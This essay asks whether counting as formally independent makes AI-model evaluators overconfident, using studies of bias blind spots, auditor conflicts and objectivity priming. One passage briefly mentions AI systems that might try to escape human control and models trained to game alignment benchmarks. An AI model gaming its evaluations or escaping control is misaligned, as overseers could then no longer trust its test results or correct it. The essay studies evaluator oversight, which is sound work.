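# How formal independence can make AI evaluators overconfident in their own neutrality

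## What formal independence covers and what it leaves

Companies that build frontier AI models let some outside organisations test those models and check the companies' safety claims. Such an organisation usually counts as independent if the company it assesses does not own it, govern it or pay it for a particular finding. An organisation that holds no shares in the company and accepts no fee can follow every rule of independence and still have something to lose. When its staff write up their results on the newest model, the next may be only a few months away, and they can test that one before release only if the company lets them back in.

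Formal independence may itself make matters worse, because people who know they count as independent may worry less about their own bias and so catch less of it. Researchers have studied parts of this idea in psychology, finance and medicine. Nobody appears to have tested it experimentally on AI evaluators, so any argument for or against it has to rely on those partial studies.

### Who tests frontier models, and why

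Nonprofits do much of the work, and METR is among the best known. METR lists among its output for September and October 2026 a test of Claude Opus 5.5 before the AI company Anthropic released it, Senate testimony on incidents involving AI agents, and a review of part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models. Governments run institutes for the same purpose, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which belongs to an international network that has written guidance on best practice for outside evaluators. Commercial firms have also started to take part. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic thought pooled or government money would be better.

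Evaluators attack a model to see whether its safeguards hold (red-teaming), score it on sets of hard tasks, or study one danger in depth, such as the model helping someone make a pathogen. Increasingly, they also examine the company that developed the model by reading its internal risk assessments and interviewing its staff.

The argument for using outside evaluators starts from secrecy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the details that matter for safety are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret, so neither publishing everything nor leaving companies to assess themselves is a solution. Anthropic gives much the same reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that it cannot publish details of its computing power or training, so it shows them to evaluators, who then publish reasoned conclusions.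 The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, adds that third parties can confirm a developer's claims and supply expertise the developer lacks.

Politicians have also taken up independent evaluation, but the law covers it unevenly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions in laws, bills and official guidance. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party; some do both. In the European Union, the AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be, and published the results as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In the United States, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment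 in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry schemes. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. For now, AI companies usually choose their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes this reliance on companies' own tests, or on vendors they selected, to support safety claims.

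### What an independent evaluator has to satisfy

AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent third-party AI evaluations, is the nearest thing to a common rulebook. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published it on December 4, 2025. The nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR, RAND and SecureBio were among the other founding members, and the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

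Two parts of AEF-1 deal with an evaluator's ties to the company it assesses. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a hostile reading of the standard, quotes both. Under the first, the company must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Under the second, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, using a checklist that covers, among other things, whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. The evaluator must also disclose any equity stake that a competitor holds in it.

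The remaining conditions concern whether the evaluator can do the job at all. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise them:

- technical access, which means at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally a view of its internal workings
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
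- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results
- openness about method

In September 2026 the Forum went further with an open letter on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations had signed when it came out, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

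1. No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluating organisation or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. It should keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
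3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter, and the company may redact their reports only for a limited time and only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and funding that will survive a bad report.
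5. Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, including the same data and physical spaces and candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

Formal independence, in the narrow sense relevant to the hypothesis, means meeting stated criteria for separateness from the assessed company. In the letter, these criteria are all in the first condition, and in AEF-1 they are in the clause on control and the questions about conflicts. The letter allows a fixed fee because the only payment it excludes is payment that depends on the findings.

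Other definitions are broader. Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, and can also run the tests, repeat them and keep working over time. An organisation free to publish whatever it liked could still fall short if it relied on resources that someone else could withdraw. When they scored real projects, they counted a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource but computing credits from a provider as only partly so. The broader definition probably better describes what the public wants from an evaluator, but it is much harder to certify because a checklist can only cover things that someone can check.

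### The conflicts that stay behind

A residual conflict is an interest or tie that can sway the judgement of an evaluator who has met the formal criteria. Three such conflicts matter most in AI evaluation.

The first is access dependence, meaning that evaluators rely on the company for models, data and permission to return. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies usually share non-public information with outsiders under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can do a lot to shape the timing, the scope and what is made public. Adan and colleagues, drawing on work by the technology critic Meredith Whittaker, describe an implicit pressure on researchers to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. The letter's fourth condition forbids retaliation, but the protections it specifies are against lawsuits and loss of funds, and it does not mention companies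 declining to invite evaluators back.

Evaluators often share a profession with company researchers, and sometimes a past or future employer. Embedding evaluators in the company adds daily contact. People from METR spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, unpaid except for free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Evaluators find out what is going on through the candid conversations that the letter asks for, but those conversations also lead people to like and trust each other.

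Reputation is the least obvious of the three, partly because it need not bias an evaluator in the company's favour. An evaluator that has published a method or forecast would like the next result to support it. One known for toughness has a reason to find fault, and one that hopes to sit on official panels has a reason to look moderate. Rules about shares and fees don't address these incentives.

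Conflicts like these matter because evaluation requires judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught a model to game them. Even with deep access, the evidence can stay ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the public version, as its contract allowed, had "multiple plausible interpretations". Someone has to choose between the interpretations, and their preferences can influence that choice without anyone noticing.

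### The hypothesis as four links

The claim that independence breeds overconfidence is really a chain of smaller claims, and a researcher could test each one separately.

1. The status of being independent raises self-perceived objectivity, a person's belief that their own judgements are unbiased. To test this, tell some judges that they meet a standard of independence, tell others nothing, and ask both groups how biased they think they are.
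2. Higher self-perceived objectivity lowers vigilance, the effort a judge puts into looking for and correcting bias in their own judgement. Here the thing to measure is behaviour: whether the judge rechecks a convenient result, or asks a sceptic to read the draft.
3. With less vigilance, the residual conflicts sway the judgement more. The conflict has to stay the same size in the comparison, otherwise a change in the conflict could pass for a change in care.
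4. The evaluator and the audience both end up too confident in the result. This calls for a comparison between how accurate they think the verdict is and how accurate it turns out to be.

If any of the first three links fails, the chain doesn't reach the verdict. Filling in a conflict checklist might, for instance, make evaluators more alert than before. But the audience's half of the fourth link can hold even if the others fail. When METR published its November assessment, an Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), attributed the findings to "an independent monitoring group". Readers who take that phrase to mean free of every conflict will trust the result too much, however careful METR was.

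Two other problems can produce the same over-favourable report, and neither is evidence for the hypothesis. One is deliberate favouritism. In a story invented by Bak-Coleman, an evaluator called Andy knowingly writes a favourable report because he fears that a lukewarm one will lose him a job offer and any return visit. The hypothesis concerns an evaluator who has the same offer but honestly believes that it made no difference. The other problem is lack of access. An evaluator who sees only the public version of a model, or only documents that the company selected, can miss a danger despite being vigilant. Better access would fix that, but it wouldn't reduce misplaced confidence and might increase it, since an evaluator with privileged access has more to lose and more reason to feel well informed.

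### A toy model

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the chain has to deliver before independence does harm. Let *k* be the pull of all the conflicts on a judge, in points on a 100-point safety score: the amount by which a judge who made no effort at correction would overrate the company's model. Let *v* be the share of that pull which vigilance corrects. The bias that remains is

*k*(1 − *v*)

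The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose an evaluator on the company's payroll has *k* = 10, with 6 points from the pay and 4 from access, friendships and reputation. The evaluator knows the position looks bad and works hard at fairness, so *v* = 0.8 and the remaining bias is 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. If the evaluator then becomes formally independent, the pay ends, *k* drops to 4, and the remaining bias depends on what happens to *v*.

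| Invented case | Pull *k* | Vigilance *v* | Bias from residual conflicts | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the payroll | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Independent, equally careful | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Independent, somewhat less careful | 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Independent, break-even | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Independent, much less careful | 4 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Independence backfires only if vigilance falls below 0.5. In the last row it does, and the independent evaluator is more biased than the paid one was. In the middle row, vigilance has dropped and the residual conflicts add twice as much bias as before, so the first three links all hold, but total bias has still fallen from 2 points to 1.6. The fourth link can hold there too, because a reader who assumes that the evaluator is as careful as ever will expect a bias of 0.8, half the actual figure. Evidence that independent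 judges become less vigilant is therefore not, by itself, evidence against independence.

METR's record fits the view that formal independence can help on balance, but cannot settle the question. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey behind it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator whose pay depended on the verdict might have published neither finding. Still, public disagreement does not show how much bias remains, because a reviewer can criticise a company's argument and still be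 too lenient about its conclusion, or be too harsh on both.

The model also puts a limit on the worst case. With the same invented pulls, a paid evaluator who corrected only half the bias would be 5 points out. If that evaluator became independent and stopped correcting altogether, the error would still fall to 4 points. Independence can increase the error only if the evaluator was previously correcting more than 60 per cent of the bias. The hypothesis is therefore a serious concern mainly if people with an obvious conflict of interest are good at correcting for it.

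## Why conflicted judges sincerely believe they are neutral

To correct a bias, a judge has to notice it and know roughly how large it is. People with a conflict of interest are often bad at both, even when the conflict is obvious and they have good reason to be accurate. This supports the hypothesis's third link, which requires that residual conflicts can sway an honest evaluator who never notices. But it also counts against the hypothesis, because a judge who corrected very little before becoming independent has little vigilance to lose.

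### How an interest gets into a judgement

Economists who model auditing have mostly treated bias as a choice between doing a proper audit and colluding with the client. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that deliberate corruption is probably the exception and that unconscious bias is far more common. The paper followed the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, both audited by Arthur Andersen. It describes a process of "moral seduction", in which pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually and most professionals are unaware of them.

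An evaluator who hopes an AI company will invite her back may notice the reassuring test results on its new model first, because people with a stake in a conclusion tend to focus on the evidence for it. When other results are too bad to ignore, she might check whether the prompt was ambiguous or the scoring script had a bug. She would be careless not to ask these questions, but she might not ask them about the results she was glad to see.

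Uneven checking can change a result substantially even when every step is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model passes fifty tests and fails fifty, and that one in five of each is faulty. If the evaluator rechecks every result, she throws out ten passes and ten failures, and the pass rate stays at 50 per cent. If she rechecks only the failures, she throws out ten of them but keeps all fifty passes, and the pass rate rises to 56 per cent.

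When a conflicted judge asks herself whether she has been fair, she remembers hours of careful checking and no wish to do the company a favour. Her memory is accurate, but it can't include the checks she never ran, which caused the bias.

Two features of auditing may make this worse, and AI evaluation has versions of both. First, auditors usually decide whether to accept accounts the client has drawn up, and people are more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one of their own. An evaluator who reviews a company's risk report is in much the same position. Second, auditors return to the same client every year. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues hypothesize that Andersen may have come to approve Enron's accounts one step at a time. In their account, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass, overlooks something slightly worse the next year to avoid disowning the earlier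 decision, and by the fourth year is helping with a cover-up.

Professionals usually deny that conflicts of interest bias their judgment. In 2000, an accounting representative told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that "we would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". At the SEC's hearings that year, industry lobbyists pointed out that nobody had found an audit tainted by the auditor's consulting work for the same client. The commissioners were looking for an email or memo that proved intent. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues reply that if the bias is unconscious, no such memo will exist, because there was no intent to record.

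That reply is sound, but it makes bias hard to prove, because the absence of a memo is equally consistent with unconscious bias and with honest, unbiased work. Real audits don't settle the matter either, since researchers disagree about whether large consulting fees have swayed auditors. Testing for bias requires an experiment in which researchers assign participants an interest and then look at their judgements.

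### Paid to be accurate, and still biased

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments. In the most informative one, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same packet about a company for sale. The agents first openly advised the buyer or seller they represented. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the company's value according to eight professors of accounting and finance.

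| $ million | Buyer's side | Seller's side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals' public valuation | 12.3 | 21.4 | 9.1 |
| Agents' private valuation | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| Effect agents thought their role had on their private valuation | −0.1 | +0.9 | 1.0 |

The agents knew that their role had affected them. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 10 (powerful bias), they rated their own bias at 4.6 on average. But they badly underestimated it. Even if every agent had subtracted the bias they admitted to, the two sides would still have been $6.7 million apart.

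These figures give a rough idea of how much conflicted people correct for their own bias. If the gap between the principals shows the uncorrected effect of taking a side, the agents corrected about 15 per cent of it. This estimate could be too high or too low, because principals had a bargaining reason to exaggerate and agents had read their principal's figure before giving their own. Still, it is far below the 60 per cent that a paid evaluator must correct in the toy model, which uses invented pulls, before independence can do any harm. People who correct as little as these agents did would almost certainly be less biased without the conflict, however complacent they became.

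Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a fixed fee, some shared in the principal's result, and some could win future business from the principal. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private valuations. A fixed fee, which the open letter on embedded evaluators allows, did not make agents neutral. The prospect of future business, the closest match to an evaluator's hope of being invited back, did not make them noticeably more biased. But with only about nine agents for each combination of side and payment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

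In another experiment, all the agents received a fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their principals. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns. The private valuations of the two sides' agents again differed, this time by $5.2 million, and closeness had no significant effect. Agents in both experiments could also bet on their own accuracy. In this one, 57 per cent bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation, but only 25 per cent of all agents were. The fourth link concerns this kind of misplaced confidence, though these agents had openly taken a side.

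The remaining experiment gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms. Half were told that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those working for the investor. This difference appeared even though the auditors had good reason to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Without a comparison group that had no such warnings, we can't tell whether the warnings made the difference smaller.

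The researchers used the same auditors to test whether people more readily accept someone else's figures. Half worked out their own answer before saying whether they accepted the company's, and the other half did so afterwards. The order made no significant difference, which counts a little against the idea that reviewing a company's draft is especially risky.

The agents had a declared side and had just argued for it, unlike a formally independent AI evaluator. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also acknowledge that some agents may have kept their private figures close to their public ones simply to be consistent. So we can infer little about METR or AISI from the size of the bias. The agents' failure to correct it is more worrying, because they had instructions, a financial incentive and some awareness of the problem.

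### Looking for bias in one's own mind

Most people think they are less biased than others, so a judge who can't measure her own bias may assume that she has less of it than other people. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight well-known biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. To check whether the students just thought poorly of the average American, the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, with students giving themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85. In another survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport also rated themselves less biased than their fellow travellers.

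The students rated themselves as no better than their classmates when it came to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a job would take. People find out about these failings, either at the time or when the deadline passes. Pronin and colleagues concluded that vanity can't fully explain why people overlook their biases, and that they do so partly because they can't observe those biases operating.

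Explaining a bias to people did little to help them see it in themselves. In another study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people overrate themselves in this way. Only 24 per cent of the 79 accepted that they had done so. Another 63 per cent said their ratings were accurate, and 13 per cent said they had been too modest. Some of them may have been right, since some people are more dependable than average.

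That excuse was not available in the last study, because people judged a bias that the researchers had produced. Twenty pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In fifteen pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. Students in these pairs rated the influence of the scores on their partner's opinion at 4.30 out of 7, on average, and on their own at 3.57. The difference on a second question, about "self-protective" tendencies, was not statistically significant.

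Most of these samples were small. *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Chandrashekar and colleagues in 2021, with a "mixed" outcome. The main effect replicated strongly: people rated themselves less biased than others by a full standard deviation, a large difference in psychology. But they also saw fewer everyday shortcomings in themselves than in others, by about a third of a standard deviation, where the original study had found no difference. Vanity therefore probably explains more of the blind spot than Pronin and colleagues allowed. The gap for biases was still about three times the gap for shortcomings, as one would expect if people also have trouble seeing their own biases.

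*Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* (Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross, 2005) examined how people judge bias in themselves and others. In one study, 127 Cornell students judged how much wishful thinking had affected their own or another student's ratings of someone's intelligence, ethics and likeability, then reported how they had decided. Those who judged their own ratings relied more on introspection (5.38 on a nine-point scale, against 4.39 for those who judged another student's). Those who judged another student's ratings relied more on general ideas about how people behave (5.74 against 4.60). In a separate study of 99 students, participants suspected more bias in another student's predictions about the future the further those predictions were from what students usually expect. This distance made no difference when they judged their own predictions.

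People also admitted to more bias in the judgements they might make in general than in the ones they had just made. An AI evaluator can therefore sign a statement that access and friendships might influence its staff, and the staff can sincerely agree, without any of them suspecting bias in their current report.

The finding most relevant to evaluators is about personal connections to an issue. Ehrlinger and colleagues approached 68 people at campus events about the Middle East, soon after violence broke out between Israelis and Palestinians in 2000. They asked Jewish, Arab and Muslim students whether a background like their own was more likely to illuminate the issue or to bias a person's view of it, and asked the same about the other side's background. Each group thought the other side's background was more biasing than its own. On balance, Arab and Muslim students saw their own background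 as a source of insight, while Jewish students saw theirs as neither illuminating nor biasing.

The same thing happened with a much less painful question, whether the university should open its varsity weight room to athletes who played only in intramural leagues. Athletes imagined a student on a committee considering the question, and marked a 16-centimetre line to show whether being a varsity or intramural athlete would help or hinder that student's clear thinking. Varsity athletes placed their mark for a fellow varsity athlete 2.4 centimetres towards "help" and their mark for an intramural athlete 4.2 centimetres towards "hinder". Intramural athletes did the reverse, by smaller distances.

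Both groups had a point, since connections do bring knowledge. An evaluator who has spent eleven weeks inside an AI company will understand it better than one who has read the published report, which is the reason to embed evaluators. But she can't feel herself becoming partial the way she can feel herself learning. When she looks back, she will credit the connection for her insight and is unlikely to blame it for any bias.

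People may still believe they are objective when they know their method is biased. *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies* (Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments. In the first, participants were told they had failed a test, and some were then asked to assess its quality by concentrating on its weaknesses. In the other two, participants rated paintings using either an openly biased or an openly objective method. Those with the biased method said it was biased, gave biased ratings and still claimed to be relatively objective. In the third experiment, participants also predicted how much the method would bias them, and afterwards they felt more objective than they had expected.

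When a company chooses which documents to show an AI evaluator, she may correctly report that the selection was one-sided and still believe that it didn't affect her conclusion. Her admission isn't evidence that she corrected for the one-sided selection, though readers may find it reassuring.

### Experts who thought they were working for one side

Unlike students who rate paintings, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists have a professional reputation at stake and a code of ethics. Courts rely on them to assess how dangerous an offender is. Field studies have found that their risk scores tend to favour the side that hired them. But *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that field studies can't show why. Lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way.

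Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by assigning the experts to sides themselves. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with two widely used risk instruments, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The supposed prosecution experts tended to give higher risk scores, and the largest difference was 0.85 of a standard deviation.

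The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* makes clear that not every expert leaned toward the side that retained them. The association's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reported a much larger effect on the more subjective of the two instruments. That is bad news for AI evaluation, which depends heavily on judgement. A fixed answer key leaves less room for an evaluator's hopes to affect the score, although she still chooses which tests to run.

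One explanation, from *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, is that being hired makes experts feel part of a team, and a kind of tunnel vision then draws their attention to evidence that suits the team. Both can happen without the expert consciously deciding.

After the experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores so they could compare them. The experts remained confident in their own objectivity, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. One forensic psychologist summed up the profession's attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". In surveys discussed in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators likewise saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. They named willpower and introspection as possible remedies, but introspection is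 a poor one because it can't detect the bias.

An evaluator's assurance that she felt no pressure should count for little. She may be right, but a biased evaluator would say the same thing and believe it. This is true of both paid and independent evaluators, so it isn't evidence that independence makes people less careful. To test that, Murrie and colleagues could have added two groups of experts with the same modest tie to the prosecution, such as the hope of future work, and told only one group that the court considered it independent. If that group had leaned further towards the prosecution than the other, the hypothesis would have some direct support.

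## Whether a label of objectivity or a good record loosens care

Nobody appears to have given experts the same tie to one side and told only some of them that they counted as independent. But several researchers have run similar experiments, in which they reminded some people of their own objectivity, or of their employer's commitment to fairness, and compared their decisions with those of people who got no reminder. The results bear on the first two links in the hypothesis, that being classed as independent makes people feel more objective and that feeling objective makes them less careful. The experiments measured how biased people's decisions were but not how hard people checked them, so any drop in vigilance is an inference.

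### Reminding people that they are objective

In an imaginary hiring task run by Uhlmann and Cohen (2007), participants discriminated more against women if they had first been led to think about how objective they were. Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014) explain in *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* that the increase appeared among participants who held strong gender stereotypes or whom the researchers had subtly primed with them. On this account, people who feel objective assume that whatever comes to mind came from an objective source, so they are more willing to act on it.

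After a failed test, an AI evaluator might first suspect a bug in the scoring script. If something has just reminded her that she is an independent expert, she may trust that suspicion more than she should. This differs a little from the hypothesis's second link, because she could be checking as much as ever but giving her hunch too much weight. The effect on her report would be much the same.

Lindner and colleagues tested whether the finding extended to age. They recruited 1,590 people through Project Implicit, a research website, and had each read about a man applying to be marketing manager at a trendy company. The man was either 31 or 54, depending on the version. One group first rated their agreement with five statements such as "My decision making is rational and objective". A second group responded to five statements about being biased now and then, and a third read the application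 without responding to any statements first. Everyone then rated the applicant from 1 to 6.

| What participants did first | Applicant aged 31 | Applicant aged 54 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions about their objectivity | 4.23 | 3.95 | 0.28 |
| Answered questions about their bias | 4.18 | 3.97 | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 4.00 | 4.07 | −0.07 |

The gaps in the first two rows were statistically significant, but the gap in the last row was not. So the objectivity effect appeared again, with a different prejudice and a large sample. The effect was small, with the combination of questionnaire and applicant's age explaining about 0.6 per cent of the variation in ratings.

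The second row fits the theory poorly. Lindner and colleagues wanted to see whether thinking about one's own bias would reduce discrimination, but it increased discrimination almost as much as thinking about one's objectivity did. They suggest that the questions backfired. Among those asked, 96 per cent agreed at least slightly that they were objective, but only 47 per cent agreed that they could be biased, so many people in the second group answered the questionnaire by denying that they could be biased.

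People who answered the bias questions before rating the applicant admitted to slightly more bias than people who answered them afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the questions convinced them of their objectivity, though that idea may still be right. The experiment also can't rule out that any questions about one's own thinking would have had the same effect, because the comparison group answered nothing beforehand. If so, a flattering label isn't the cause, and a conflict-of-interest form that asks evaluators to consider their own bias might do as much harm.

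The 96 per cent figure also weakens the case for the first link. If nearly everyone already believes they are objective, a certificate of independence can add little to that belief. But people could have agreed more strongly than they did, since the average was 1.38 on a scale that ran up to 2.5. A certificate might also work mainly as a reminder, for instance when an evaluator writes a report that opens with a statement of her independence.

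Some participants also read a sentence saying that hiring managers must obey the laws against discrimination. It made them slightly keener on applicants of both ages (4.13 against 4.01) but did not change the gap between older and younger applicants. It also led them to say that the applicant's age had mattered less to their decision and his expertise more. An evaluator who has just worked through a conflict checklist could likewise give more respectable reasons for the same verdict.

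*Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports that a direct attempt to repeat an experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen found no significant effects among male university students in Japan. Students at Hiroshima University ran the study for a course in 2016, and a single null result from a different culture doesn't refute the original. The paper recommends studying how long the reminder's effect lasts. This matters a good deal for AI evaluation because participants in these experiments choose a candidate soon after the reminder, whereas an organisation can count as independent for years, and its staff may stop thinking about that status.

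### Managers at a company that prizes merit

An independence standard labels an organisation, and its staff get the label from their employer. The closest experiments to this situation are the three in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (Castilla and Benard, 2010). The 445 participants came from business schools, and in the first study four in five had worked as managers. Each played a manager at a fictional firm and divided a $1,000 bonus pool among three employees. Two of them, a man and a woman, had the same performance score and similar comments from their supervisor. The researchers randomly swapped these comments between the two. The third employee had a lower score and was included to disguise the study's purpose.

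Before seeing the employees, participants read five core values of the company and ticked the ones they agreed with. One group read that bonuses depended entirely on performance and that the company aimed to reward everyone fairly. In the first two studies, the comparison group read that bonuses were at the manager's discretion.

| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Merit group | Shift towards the man |
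|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | Woman got $52 more | Man got $46 more | $98 |
| 2 | 115 | Woman got $47 more | Man got $34 more | $81 |
| 3 | 101 | Woman got $2 more | Man got $46 more | $48 |

The first two studies are obviously flawed because the comparison group favoured the woman, so part of the shift may have come from the talk of discretion rather than the talk of merit. Castilla and Benard tried to fix this in the third study by replacing the lines about discretion with neutral ones about how the company records evaluations and discusses them with employees. The comparison group no longer favoured the woman. The merit group still favoured the man, but the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). This study is the cleanest test of whether merit language creates bias, but its result is inconclusive, since with only 101 participants it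 could easily have missed a real effect.

Castilla and Benard suggest that the talk of discretion made participants suspect the supervisor's ratings of being unfair to women, so they compensated by giving the woman more. If so, people who have a reason to suspect bias do correct for it, and here they overcorrected. The hypothesis needs something like this, because independence can only reduce vigilance if an obvious conflict had been keeping it high. But these participants were correcting for bias in somebody else's ratings, and the bias blind spot makes that much easier than correcting for one's own. Castilla and Benard also mention that participants may have favoured the woman to avoid looking prejudiced themselves.

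These results do not show that the merit group felt more objective. Participants in the first study rated the company as more meritocratic after reading its values (4.05 out of 7, against 3.57), but their opinion of the supervisor and the evaluation process did not change. Castilla and Benard did not test why the effect occurs, but they suggest that managers who endorse a fair company may come to feel unbiased, and may then put less effort into guarding against stereotypes. Those two steps are very close to the hypothesis's first two links, but the experiments tested the label's effect on decisions without measuring either step.

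They also found that the merit language affected bonuses more than participants' ratings of whether to promote or dismiss someone. They had predicted this because they thought people show less bias where others would notice it. An AI evaluator's verdict is visible, but almost nobody sees which odd results she chose to investigate, so by this reasoning the bias should be worst in the investigation. Another possible explanation is that participants had to split a fixed sum for bonuses, so they could not be generous to both employees, but they could give both the same high rating for promotion.

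These experiments resemble AI evaluation more closely than the hiring studies do in one respect, because an evaluator also agrees to principles that her employer wrote. But the bias in these experiments came from stereotypes that participants already held, and participants had nothing to gain from paying the man more. An evaluator who hopes to visit an AI company again has a personal interest in the result. Feeling objective might make her trust that hope, as it seems to make people trust a stereotype, but these experiments did not test the effect of personal interests.

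### Professional pride

Belonging to a profession can also make people feel above influence. In *The Professionalism Paradox*, management researcher Sah (2022) argues that people who think of themselves as highly professional can be more vulnerable to conflicts of interest. Sah told Lab Manager that financial advisers and doctors often claim that their professionalism protects them and that they can "manage their own brains".

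Sah's explanation is that a strong professional self-image often goes with a shallow idea of what professionalism involves. A doctor who thinks of professionalism as part of her character has little reason to take precautions. An employer who shares her view may rely on staff having good values and neglect monitoring, an approach that Sah says can fail or even make things worse. Sah would instead define professionalism as things people do consistently, and combine good values with outside controls. Sah (2024) makes the same case in *Deep Professionalism* for doctors whose financial interests compete with their patients' interests.

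This is an argument about professionals in general, not an experiment that gave some of them a stronger professional self-image than others. The link could also run the other way, since people who face conflicts every day may most need to tell themselves they are professional.

Sah's distinction is still useful for thinking about formal independence, which describes an organisation and doesn't require any particular researcher to do anything. If Sah is right, evaluators who treat independence as a fact about themselves are more likely to become complacent than those who treat it as a routine, such as rechecking passes as often as failures, because a routine gives them specific steps to follow.

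### How a good deed might excuse a bad one

Moral licensing, in which people behave less well after doing something that shows them to be good, might have a similar effect. The best-known experiments are by Monin and Miller (2001). *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that in some of them, people who had the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were afterwards more likely to favour discrimination in an imaginary hiring decision. *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023) describes another, in which people who first chose a Black woman for an imaginary job were then more willing to prefer a White man for a second job than people who had not had the chance to choose her.

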